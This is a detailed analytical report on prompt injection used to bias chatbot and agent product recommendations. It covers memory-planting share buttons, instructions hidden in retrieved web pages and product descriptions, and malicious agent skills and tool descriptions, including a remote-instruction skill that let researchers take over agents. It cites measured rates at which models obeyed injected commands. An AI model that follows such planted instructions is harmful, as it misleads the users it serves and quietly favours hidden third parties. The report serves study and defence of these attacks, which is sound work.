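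Markee is right that consent matters. A button clearly labeled as saving the site to the chatbot's memory would not count as prompt injection if the shopper clicked it knowingly. But several known buttons fail his test. Berry's sample button is labeled only "Summarize in ChatGPT", but its link also asks ChatGPT to remember his company as a source. Reflectiz found the same mismatch on the blog of a company that sells consent-management software. A web security company invited readers of its competitor comparisons to ask AI instead of taking its word, and its Grok button included a request to save the company as a trusted source.

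A careful user can still find the request by hovering over the link or reading the message in the chat. But hovering does not work on a phone, and Berry says most AI use is on mobile devices. If the chatbot sends the message automatically, the user may see the request only after the chatbot has acted on it. Analytics Insight's marketing article *How to Use Social Sharing Buttons to Boost AI Visibility?* warns that prompts to remember or cite a site create a bad experience unless the button clearly discloses them.

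A saved note can contain a company's judgement of its own expertise, which the chatbot may use in later answers without telling the user where it came from. A bookmark, by contrast, only stores an address, and the user decides when to open it.

Buttons can be useful without any request for the chatbot to remember the site. On Leite's Culinaria, a food blog that Markee examined, readers clicked the button for ingredient substitutions 5,416 times and the one for a summary 745 times. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between comparable five-month periods, but the blog had also added written summaries to some pages, and there was no control group. Markee says there is no evidence that the buttons directly increase chatbot citations at scale.

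### What chatbot providers have changed

Microsoft says Copilot now blocks known injection patterns and separates users' instructions from external content. Separating the two does little against a pre-filled link, because the link delivers the outsider's text as the user's message. Copilot also lets users view and delete its saved memories.

ChatGPT's original memory, from 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past conversations. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes how ChatGPT puts the resulting profile of the user into the context of later chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduces a new version that relies much more on this process and gives users a summary they can read and correct. OpenAI began rolling this version out to paying users in the US on 4 June 2026, according to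 Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*.

The change could make pre-filled links either less or more effective. Explicit requests may now carry less weight. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complains that ChatGPT seems to keep only a high-level summary of instructions they had deliberately saved. But a clicked prompt also becomes part of the chat history that the background process uses. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* warns that AI agents typically don't separate trusted from untrusted sources when they summarise their context.

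OpenAI's October 2026 rule that explicit instructions outrank inferred preferences does little to protect a shopper who asks for a recommendation with no brand in mind.

Users can delete a planted note if they notice it, but deleting the conversation does not always remove it. Zahn (2026) reports in *AI that remembers* that deleting a conversation in Claude also removes what Claude remembered from it, while some other chatbots keep those memories until the user deletes them separately in the settings.

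## Instructions in web pages and documents that a chatbot retrieves

Unlike text in a pre-filled link, which goes directly into the user's message, an instruction on a web page reaches the model only if the chatbot's search software selects that page. Many experiments skip this selection or guarantee that the planted text is selected, as Kaya and colleagues did with their customer review.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what difference the missing steps make. They altered product descriptions in a simulated shopping assistant, reran the whole search and recorded how far each description got.

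### Three steps from document to answer

The assistant works like many RAG systems:

1. A retriever compares the shopper's question with every product description and passes on the ten that match best.
2. A reranker, which in this case is a language model, reads those ten together, puts them in a new order and passes on the top five.
3. The answering model, or generator, reads the five and recommends three products.

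Suppose a seller adds an instruction to its description of a pair of earbuds. Three conditions must then hold, and each requires the one before:

- **Retrieval survival:** the altered description is among the ten that the retriever passes on.
- **Reranking exposure:** the reranker places it among the five that the answering model receives.
- **Generation success:** the earbuds appear among the three recommendations.

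Reranking exposure means that the instruction was in the answering model's input. Generation success is a looser measure of whether the model followed the instruction, because the model might, for ordinary reasons, recommend any product in its input.

The chance of success from end to end is the product of three conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(in the top five, if retrieved) × P(recommended, if in the top five)

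Each probability covers only the cases that passed the previous step, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. In an invented example, shoppers ask 200 questions that the earbuds might suit. The retriever passes on the altered description for 160 of them (80%). The reranker puts it in the top five for 80 of those 160 (50%), and the model recommends the earbuds for 60 of those 80 (75%). The end-to-end success rate is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.30, or 60 of the 200 questions.

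Most earlier studies of such attacks put the altered document in a fixed list and gave it directly to the answering model. This sets the first two probabilities to 1, so in the invented example the measured success rate would be about 75% instead of 30%.

### How the altered descriptions fared

Yin and colleagues used a public set of Amazon search queries and products, with human ratings of how well each product fits each query. They tested 200 queries with each of two retrievers. BM25 matches words, and the other compares numerical representations of meaning. For each query, they altered either the product that the reranker had originally placed sixth, just outside the top five, or the one it had placed tenth, giving 800 targets for each attack. Neither product would have reached the answering model without the alteration, so the success rate on clean descriptions was zero.

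They tried seven published attacks from three families:

- **Instruction override** (one attack) adds a fixed command to favour the document, whatever it contains.
- **LLM-driven attacks** (three, called CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP) use another language model to write the added text and revise it according to the target system's responses.
- **Gradient-based attacks** (three) use the target model's internal calculations to choose a string of tokens, which requires full access to the model.

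The table shows results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers. The two conditional columns are ratios of rates reported in the paper. For the last column, the researchers forced the altered description to stay in the retrieved list but still ran the reranker.

| Attack | Retrieved | In the top five, if retrieved | Recommended, if in the top five | End-to-end success | Success with retrieval guaranteed |
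|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 59% | 35% | 72% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| CORE-review | 92% | 66% | 76% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| CORE-reason | 95% | 71% | 79% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| TAP | 88% | 49% | 94% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| Gradient-based (average of three) | 75% | 5% | 34% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Across all seven attacks, 79.9% of the altered descriptions were still retrieved. For instruction override, only 59.3% were, and its overall success rate was about two-thirds lower than when retrieval was guaranteed.

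The reranker generally helped the attacker. In a separate test with a fixed set of ten documents, adding the reranker raised average success by 16.5 percentage points because it moved altered descriptions up the list. Passing only the top five documents to the answering model, instead of all ten, then lowered success by 4.6 points. Since the reranker is also a language model, it can follow an injected instruction before the answering model processes any documents.

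Most of the damage may happen there. The answering model recommends three of the five products it receives, so a random choice would include any given product 60% of the time. With instruction override and the two CORE attacks, the model recommended the targeted product 72–79% of the time, which is not far above chance. TAP had a clearer effect on the answering model itself, with a rate of 94%.

The gradient-based attacks ended with success rates of 0.5–2.5%, depending on the attack and retriever. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that these attacks hardly worked on this model to begin with, although the researchers attribute the low rates to retrieval and reranking. The rates were also 0.5–2.5% when retrieval was guaranteed. When the researchers also skipped the reranker and gave all ten products to the answering model, it recommended the altered product, listed tenth, only 1–2% of the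 time.

The paper's introduction gives an average loss of 13.8% for the three attacks that remained effective. The detailed results show a fall from about 54% to 47%, which is 6.9 percentage points, or 13% of the starting value.

Even this loss disappeared for products that started in sixth place, whose success rate averaged about 33% across all seven attacks whether or not retrieval was guaranteed. Both CORE attacks did better in the full pipeline than with guaranteed retrieval, and CORE-reason reached 69.5%. The paper concludes that earlier protocols substantially overstated the threat. That holds for plain override instructions and for products some way down the list, but not for every attack on a product that was already close to being selected.

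It is also doubtful whether the CORE attacks are prompt injection, because the sample texts that guide them read like buying advice or a customer's review and contain no command to the model. TAP's samples do contain commands, so the evidence on actual injected instructions comes mainly from instruction override, at 14.8%, and TAP, at 40.3%.

### Why an instruction can make a page harder to find

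A retriever ranks documents by how well they match the question, and an instruction to a chatbot is usually about something else. The ranking formula BM25, for example, scores a document higher for containing words from the query, especially rare ones, and lower for being long. Adding an instruction to an earbud description therefore tends to lower its score on questions about earbuds, because the text gets longer without matching more of the query.

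The other kind of retriever turns the question and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for the closest match. Instructions to a chatbot in a product description move the description's embedding away from those of questions about earbuds. If the product is near the cutoff, a small drop in similarity is enough for a competitor to replace it.

The results fit this explanation. With instruction override, BM25 still retrieved 50.5% of the tenth-place products, and the embedding-based retriever still retrieved 68.0%. Sixth-place products, which could usually fall further before being cut, were retrieved more often, at 67.5% and 81.5%. Product descriptions are short, so the effect may differ on longer web pages.

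Honest rewriting can also make pages harder to retrieve. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test search engine with about 171,000 web pages and rewrote pages to make AI systems cite them more. When they changed only the body text, the pages' presence fell by about 9% in the top 20 search results, 16% in the top ten after reranking and 6% in the final citations, according to Martinez's (2026) survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*.

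Retrieval is not a dependable defence, however, because attackers can tune malicious text to be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on 11 standard document collections, natural questions almost always retrieved malicious text tuned in this way but never retrieved untuned malicious text.

The "never" is compatible with the 59.3% survival rate for instruction override because the two studies tested different things. Chang and colleagues tested whether malicious text could get into the results by itself, while Yin and colleagues attached it to products already in the results. An attacker who controls a relevant page therefore starts with a large advantage.

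### Screening documents before the model reads them

Yin and colleagues also trained a small detector, starting from Meta's Prompt Guard, on altered and clean descriptions from 104 queries. They measured its performance by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most altered documents and raises few false alarms. They report an F1 of 97.3% in the introduction. In the results section, they report 96.9% for a test set in which half the documents were altered, and 81.2% for a more realistic set in which about one in ten was. About 29% of the alarms in the more realistic set were false, and that share would be higher on the open web if altered pages are rarer there.

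The test used new queries but the same seven attacks as the training, so it does not show whether the detector would recognise a new attack. The three existing detectors tested, including the original Prompt Guard, missed nearly all of the CORE texts.

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a different screen, which checks a document's relevance, signs of search spam and resemblance to an instruction. It withholds suspicious documents and replaces them with lower-ranked search results. The researchers tested it with 300 queries on a collection of scientific abstracts, to which they had added pages carrying injected instructions. With BM25, a keyword-based ranking method, the screen reduced the share of these pages that reached the top ten from 94.1% to 15.8%. It wrongly withheld about 0.6% of clean documents. The researchers had used all four types of injected page while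 developing the screen, so it could perform worse on an unfamiliar type.

They then gave 104 of the altered pages to two small language models. Without the screen, every page reached the models, but the researchers could not confirm that either model ever carried out the injected task. Four cases remained unclear for each combination of model and prompt. The screen clearly reduced what the models read, but the experiment could not show that it reduced how often they followed injected instructions, because there were no confirmed cases without it.

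### How live chatbots search

The shopping assistant in Yin and colleagues' study is a simplified version of a commercial one. A single 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, served as both reranker and generator, and the researchers chose it partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable. The assistant received only product titles and bullet points, while a real shop could also use ratings, sales and brand reputation.

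Chatbot companies do not publish their full search pipelines, so outsiders have to infer how the pipelines work. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company through its developer interface.

| Chatbot | Share of the 1,000 prompts that led to a search | Searches per user prompt | Results per search | Share of results cited |
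|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14% | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13% |
| Claude | 83% | 1.8 | 9.2 | 20% |
| Grok | 77% | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 58% | 2.6 | 5.5 | 34% |

The first column comes from the developer interface and the others from the donated conversations. The averages in the second column cover only prompts that led to a search.

A chatbot that does not search cannot read a planted page, so Martinez's version of the formula starts with the probability of a search. If the shopping assistant in the invented example searched for only 14% of questions, its end-to-end success rate would fall from 30% to about 4%. The actual search rate depends on the subject. Amani and colleagues found, for instance, that travel questions led to searches more often than health questions.

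The chatbots also rewrite the user's question, using earlier parts of the conversation, and often run several searches. An outsider therefore cannot know the exact query in advance, although each extra search gives a page another chance to appear. The chatbots' search engines favour different sites, too. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's.

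Citations are a poor guide to which pages a chatbot has retrieved. Depending on the chatbot and setting, 14–53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched search results that the answer did not cite. An instruction injected into a page could likewise influence an answer that does not cite that page.

A chatbot may fetch a page without the model reading it. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unique codes in test pages and asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. None returned text that a page adds by running JavaScript, and all three appeared to discard everything inside script blocks. OpenAI's service downloaded some file types, such as Markdown and CSV, but did not use them. xAI's service ignored anything after the first half megabyte.

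All three services kept copies of pages and used them to answer other customers' questions. OpenAI's kept a copy for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give outdated answers for a day or more after a page changed. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version, about 60% of its answers still reflected the old one. The study did not involve prompt injection, but the same delay would presumably let chatbots go on reading an injected instruction for hours after a site owner deleted it.

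### Once a recent model has read the page

Two 2026 studies tested newer models on only the last step, from search results to recommendation. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) altered the search results given to 13 models to promote a chosen product or service. Instructions hidden in a page's code succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average. When three fake sources appeared to agree on the recommendation, the rate was 24.8%. For these models, the chance of a top-five result being recommended would be close to zero with a crude hidden instruction, but not with false evidence.

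Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN*, had a much higher success rate with two Claude models. They saved real search results, edited one page and gave the set back to the model, then revised the page for up to 20 rounds based on the model's answers. The business they chose to promote came first in 62 of 124 trials. The successful edits worked about 80% of the time on average when the researchers repeated them in new sessions. Plain claims about the ranking generally worked better than commands.

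By contrast, in the study of 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 12.5% of cases. Caville and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5, but used Claude Sonnet 5 rather than Sonnet 4.6. Differences in method could explain much of the gap. Caville and colleagues promoted real businesses that the edited pages already mentioned, and they could keep revising until something worked. The study of 13 models tested each model on a fixed set of altered results.

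Both studies assumed that the altered page had already reached the model, and Caville and colleagues state that they did not test retrieval or reranking. Their rates cannot simply be multiplied by Yin and colleagues' survival rates, because the models, documents and wording all differ. Martinez found the same gap in the wider literature up to July 2026. The studies he reviewed give strong evidence that a document can change an answer once a chatbot has retrieved it, but none showed a technique with a stable, lasting effect on whether chatbots from different companies find a page.

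## Instructions in third-party skills, tools and custom chatbots

When a user or operator adds a stranger's text to a chatbot's setup, that text can enter the context in every conversation, whereas a web page has to compete for a place in the search results each time the chatbot looks something up. Such text includes the instructions that creators of custom chatbots write and users do not see, tool descriptions from outside servers, and agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user installs to extend an AI agent.

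Most of the available measurements cover skills for coding agents and personal agents, which can run programs on the user's computer. These measurements are a poor guide to ordinary consumer chatbots.

### Custom chatbots and outside tools

OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, write their standing instructions, and publish them in its GPT Store. Suppose a shopper picks a GPT advertised as giving independent advice on earbuds, but its creator has instructed it to favour one brand. The creator is in the operator's position, so a model that follows the instruction hierarchy will tend to favour that brand.

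Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 GPTs in the store and found policy violations in 2,051 (0.27%), according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The violations included privacy leaks and harmful content. Hidden brand preferences are a different problem, and the 0.27% does not measure how common they are.

Outside developers also supply tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024 for connecting AI applications to other services. The owner of an MCP server writes the descriptions that the model uses to decide which tool to call, and can change them later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the model reliably chose tools whose descriptions were written to appeal to it. A retailer could use such a description to get the model to call its tool for questions about earbud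 prices, without giving the model an explicit command.

Earlier extensions had tighter limits. OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin before publication, and a plugin could perform only the operations its developer had declared. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024 and directed developers to custom GPTs and later to MCP. MCP tools still have defined operations, but nobody has to review them before publication. Skills replace the defined operations with instructions in ordinary language, so people who can't program can also write skills.

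### How a skill enters the context

Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. Several dozen products now support it, including the coding agents Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which has a header with the skill's name and description, followed by its instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and other documents.

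To save space in the context, the agent loads a skill in stages. With a skill for comparing headphones, it would work like this:

1. **At startup**, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt.
2. **When the shopper asks about earbuds**, the model judges from the description that the skill is relevant and opens the full instructions.
3. **Later**, if the instructions call for it, the agent opens more files, runs scripts or fetches material from the internet. When it runs a script, the model normally receives only the output and not the code.

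An instruction hidden in the description is therefore in the context from the start, even if the user never needs the skill. Li and colleagues warn that a reviewer may study the full instructions and skim the header, although the header reaches the model more often. The model also uses the description to judge whether the skill is relevant, so a skill's author could get it used for most shopping questions by claiming that it suits all of them.

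### Why a skill carries more authority than a web page

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in web pages, but a user installs a skill so that the agent will follow the skill's instructions.

A skill's name and description go directly into the system prompt, and Li and colleagues say that agents treat the skill's full instructions as an extension of that prompt. The instruction hierarchy therefore does not help against a malicious skill. But when a skill conflicts with the user's request, whether the agent follows the skill depends on the model and the product.

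Users normally approve a skill once, when they install it, and the approval carries over to later sessions even if the author changes the instructions. A skill's header can list the tools the skill may use, but the standard does not require products to enforce the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies it, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents does not.

### Malicious authors, hostile sources and careless authors

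A skill can be dangerous because its author put harmful instructions or code in it. Even a skill with an honest author can expose the agent to indirect injection if it fetches web pages or forum posts. An honest author can also be careless, for instance by telling the agent to print a password, which puts the user at risk even if nobody injects anything.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, measured all of these problems. Their report for the security company Snyk, dated 5 February 2026, covers 3,984 skills from ClawHub, the main registry for the personal agent OpenClaw. They also scanned the 100 most used skills on another site, skills.sh. Automated detectors flagged the following shares:

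| Finding | All ClawHub skills | Top 100 on skills.sh | 76 confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches untrusted content | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |
| Handles passwords or keys insecurely | 7.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Contains prompt injection | 2.6% | 0% | 91% |
| Contains malicious code | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |

The 17.7% measures exposure to hostile text. A skill that collects customer reviews of earbuds would count, although collecting reviews is its job. The researchers did not establish that anyone had planted instructions in the sources these skills fetch.

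The 91% may not hold for all malicious skills. The researchers chose the 76 skills from those their detectors had flagged, and they did not have time to check every flagged skill. Malicious skills that the detectors missed could use a different mix of techniques. The figure shows that malicious authors often combined code with deceptive instructions, but it does not measure how often an agent obeyed those instructions.

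Some skills tell agents to download new instructions later. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, told agents to download new versions of the skill's files from the site. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that this would let the site's operator take control of its 1.5 million users' agents. They do not report that the operator did so.

According to Li and colleagues, researchers at Air Security, another company, tested the method in June 2026. They built a skill with harmless files that sent agents to a documentation page they controlled. A community repository accepted the skill, and no scanner found anything wrong with it. The researchers advertised the skill on Instagram. After people installed it, the researchers put the harmful instructions on the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

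Before the page changed, this skill looked the same as a legitimate one that relies on an outside source. Air Security found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5%) relied on instructions from outside sources it considered untrustworthy. A reviewer can see that such a skill is exposed but often cannot tell what its author, or the owner of the outside page, intends.

### How many skills are malicious

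Liu and colleagues made the largest of these attempts to confirm malicious skills by running them. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index public code repositories. They studied skills for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and narrowed them down in three steps:

- Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious.
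- The researchers ran these in isolated environments containing fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented server.
- Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 confirmed skills are about 0.16% of the total. A single actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of them. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

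The method limits false alarms but can miss harmful skills. It treated the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern as probably harmless, and it stopped each run after 60 seconds. It could have missed a skill that acted only on a particular request, or one that relied on a web page that was still harmless during the test. The 0.16% is therefore closer to a minimum for these two registries.

### The claim that malicious skills made up a fifth of a registry

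*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats a much higher figure from Cisco, that a campaign called ClawHavoc planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. Cisco gave no source for the claim, which it made on 23 March 2026 while announcing a security product for OpenClaw.

In its first audit, the security company Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February it had found 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%.

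Cisco's 20% figure may come from Bitdefender's *OpenClaw Exploitation in Enterprise Networks*, which reported almost 900 malicious skills when ClawHub had about 5,000. But Bitdefender linked only a little over 300 of those skills to ClawHavoc and attributed others to separate campaigns. Cisco appears to have attributed the skills of several campaigns to ClawHavoc, and to have used a share from early February that was out of date by late March. On another page, Cisco uses Koi's figure of 11.9% instead.

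| Source | Registry and date | Malicious skills | Share | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | Behaviour when run, then manual review |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | Manual check of some flagged skills |
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | Audit of every skill |
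| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | 824 of over 10,700 | 7.7% | Continued scanning |
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Almost 900 of about 5,000 | Nearly 20% | Automated scan |
| Cisco | ClawHub, stated in March 2026 | Over 800, total not given | Roughly 20% | No source given |

Much of the gap between 0.16% and 20% comes from differences between the registries. ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old, and some accounts uploaded them in bulk. Bitdefender traced 354 malicious packages to one user. Malicious skills from a few people could therefore make up a large share of a young registry, and that share could fall quickly as other people added skills.

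Counts depend on method too, since those from ClawHub in early February range from 1.9% to nearly 20%. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, also judged 1.9% of ClawHub skills (49 of 2,556) likely to be malicious. The match may be a coincidence, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues got 1.9% partly because they had not finished their review.

Even an accurate count of malicious skills would mix prompt injection with social engineering. ClawHavoc skills typically listed malware as a required program and included instructions for installing it. Bitdefender classifies this as social engineering because the user ran the install command. If an agent ran the command by itself, it would be following an injected instruction, but the registry counts do not separate the two cases.

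The counts also don't show how many people installed the skills. Li and colleagues summarise a Zenity Labs report that one malicious skill on skills.sh had more than 1.7 million recorded installations in July 2026. They list inflated popularity figures among the campaign's methods, so the true number may be lower. The hosting sites removed the skill within 12 hours of a warning, but copies remained elsewhere and on users' computers.

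### What agents did with malicious skills

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave once a malicious skill is installed. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary request, such as editing a document or analysing a spreadsheet, and a skill for the job. The skill contained an attack in 91 tasks and was harmless in the other 50. Ten of the attacks came from real ClawHub skills with many downloads. For the other 81, the researchers added attacks to popular harmless skills.

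They ran every task in an isolated environment with fake credentials and servers. An attack succeeded only if the agent produced evidence that the researchers had specified in advance, such as a changed settings file. They tested each model with a minimal set of tools and some models inside a full agent product as well. The table gives shares of the 91 malicious tasks, calculated from the published counts:

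| Model | Minimal tools: succeeded | Minimal tools: blocked | Coding agent: succeeded | Coding agent: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 33% | 36% (Claude Code) | 62% |
| Claude Haiku | 30% | 1% | 79% (Claude Code) | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47% | 0% | 70% (Codex CLI) | 2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60% | 0% | 59% (Codex CLI) | 2% |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | 53% | 1% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 64% | 1% | – | – |
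| GLM 5.1 | 80% | 11% | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 5% | – | – |

In the remaining tasks, the agent did not reach or trigger the attack, or the result was unclear. Results were unclear for 56 of Claude Haiku's 91 tasks with minimal tools, so its 30% figure is not very informative.

More attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in Claude Code than with minimal tools, but more were also blocked. Zhuang and colleagues see this as evidence that the product can strengthen active defences. But among attacks that either succeeded or were blocked, 36% succeeded with minimal tools (17 of 47) and 37% in Claude Code (33 of 89). Claude Code seems mainly to have exposed Sonnet to more of the attacks, without making it better at refusing them.

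The researchers also ran two models in OpenClaw but did not consider those results reliable, because the models worked poorly with it. The published outcomes for each of these runs add up to 100, although there were only 91 tasks.

These success rates include both cases where agents obeyed injected instructions and cases where they ran scripts that did the requested job and secretly did something else. An agent can run such a script without reading its code. Agents tended to do better against attacks that contained recognisable injected instructions or suspicious hidden text than against those whose harmful step resembled routine setup, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service.

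The rates are not estimates of everyday risk, because the researchers chose tasks to cover 16 types of harm evenly, not in proportion to how often each type appears on ClawHub. The models tested also date from spring 2026 or earlier.

### Screening skills before installation

ClawHub added automated checks in response to the February findings, including VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus scanners. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious skill packages that Zhuang and colleagues uploaded to it. Real malware would be easier to detect in one respect, because VirusTotal relies partly on recognising known threats and the researchers had replaced dangerous servers with harmless ones. A language model that reviewed the meaning of the files flagged 80 of the 91, along with 2 of the 50 harmless skills.

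Ou and colleagues tested several scanners on the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed and on 299 harmless ones. Their own scanner, which runs on a small language model, caught 73.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. Skill-Vetter caught 89.2% but wrongly flagged 23.8%.

Even a 4.8% false-alarm rate is a problem when malicious skills are rare. In a registry of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, the scanner would catch about 118 of them and raise about 4,800 false alarms. About one alarm in forty would be correct, so blocking every flagged skill would mostly block harmless ones.

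### Skills that steer recommendations

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. One of them, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

The skill required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question. Each entry included an affiliate link, which could earn the publisher a commission, and the agent was required to use these links every time. By editing the list, the publisher could change which products agents recommended at any time, without changing the skill.

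A user who asked for a fair comparison would therefore get advice based on a list the publisher had an interest in shaping. This is the closest case to the biased earbud adviser, but it shows only that somebody planted the instructions. Unit 42 does not report how many people used the skill or how often an agent followed it, and it did not compare the agent's recommendations with and without the skill. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them.

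The registry studies do not measure changes in recommendations either. AgentTrap includes attacks that tamper with an agent's output, but its overall success rates do not separate out product recommendations. OpenClaw can also run commands and read files on its user's computer, which many consumer chatbots cannot do. A chatbot without those abilities could still give the same biased advice as money-radar if it could load the skill and fetch the list.

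Liu and colleagues' method would probably miss the simplest version of this, for example a skill for choosing earbuds that contains only a written preference for one brand. Skills reached manual review only if they showed a technical sign of abuse when they ran, such as sending out a fake password or contacting an undocumented server, and this one would not.

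## Effects on product recommendations

Researchers have compared chatbots' recommendations of cameras, earbuds, hotels and restaurants with and without planted text. In some tests an injected instruction nearly doubled how often a chatbot recommended a product, and in others the product almost disappeared from the answers.

### Early tests on live search chatbots

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested two public chatbots, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own website and asked the chatbots for recommendations from those pages. Unlike in Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, the user only asked a question, and the chatbot found the pages by searching.

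When Bing chose between an invented camera and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without an injected instruction and 59.4% of the time with one. The injection raised the invented camera's rate to about that of the established brands, which was 57.9%.

With two similar invented cameras, the instruction worked by making Bing recommend the competitor less often. When neither page had an instruction, Bing recommended both cameras every time, so the first camera's rate could not rise. When the first camera's page had an instruction, Bing recommended the second camera much less often, and the first was recommended 2.5 times as often as the second.

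The researchers also tested four competing listings, with several sellers adding instructions at once. A seller gained by adding an instruction no matter what the others did. But when many did so, the chatbots recommended all of their products less often than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when given several injected instructions.

The invented pages would never have ranked well in an ordinary search, so Nestaas and colleagues told the chatbots to search the researchers' own website. The pages therefore did not have to compete for a place in the search results, a step at which many planted instructions fail. The researchers report that the method also worked with questions that did not name a site. Microsoft acknowledged the problem after the researchers reported it in March 2024.

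In December 2024 the Guardian tested ChatGPT's new search feature. Its journalists built a fake page of camera reviews, sent ChatGPT to it and asked about the camera. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT gave a normal answer when the page had no hidden text. Heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports that when the page contained hidden instructions to give a favourable assessment, ChatGPT gave one despite negative reviews on the page. Hidden text without any instructions could also change the answer.

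Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* describes the journalists' test as the first such demonstration on a live AI search tool, but Nestaas and colleagues had published theirs six months earlier. The press accounts do not report how many times the journalists repeated the test. The test shows that ChatGPT could follow such an instruction, but not how often it would or whether it would have found the page by itself.

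### One altered document among forty

An injected instruction can make some newer models less likely to recommend a product. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave seven models 40 Korean-language documents, mostly blog reviews, covering nine brands of wireless earbuds, and asked each model to recommend two products. Paeng tried to promote the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product with competitive specifications. Without any documents, two of the models never recommended it in 100 answers each.

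Four of the 40 documents were about the Edifier earbuds. Paeng altered one of them in several ways:

- **Persuasion only:** an emotional account of using the earbuds, claims of being up to date and an unfounded claim that they rank first, with no command to the model.
- **Instruction only:** explicit commands to recommend the earbuds, which made the document about 10% longer.
- **Instruction in a longer document:** the same commands, with the review expanded to about three times its length.
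- **Everything combined:** all of these changes, plus a sensational title and opening.

The table gives the hit rate for the Edifier earbuds, which is the share of trials in which they were one of the model's two recommendations. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 100 trials per condition, and the other models had 50.

| Model | Unaltered | Persuasion only | Instruction only | Instruction, longer document | Everything combined |
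|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 82% | – | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 88% | – | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 50% | – | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 24% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
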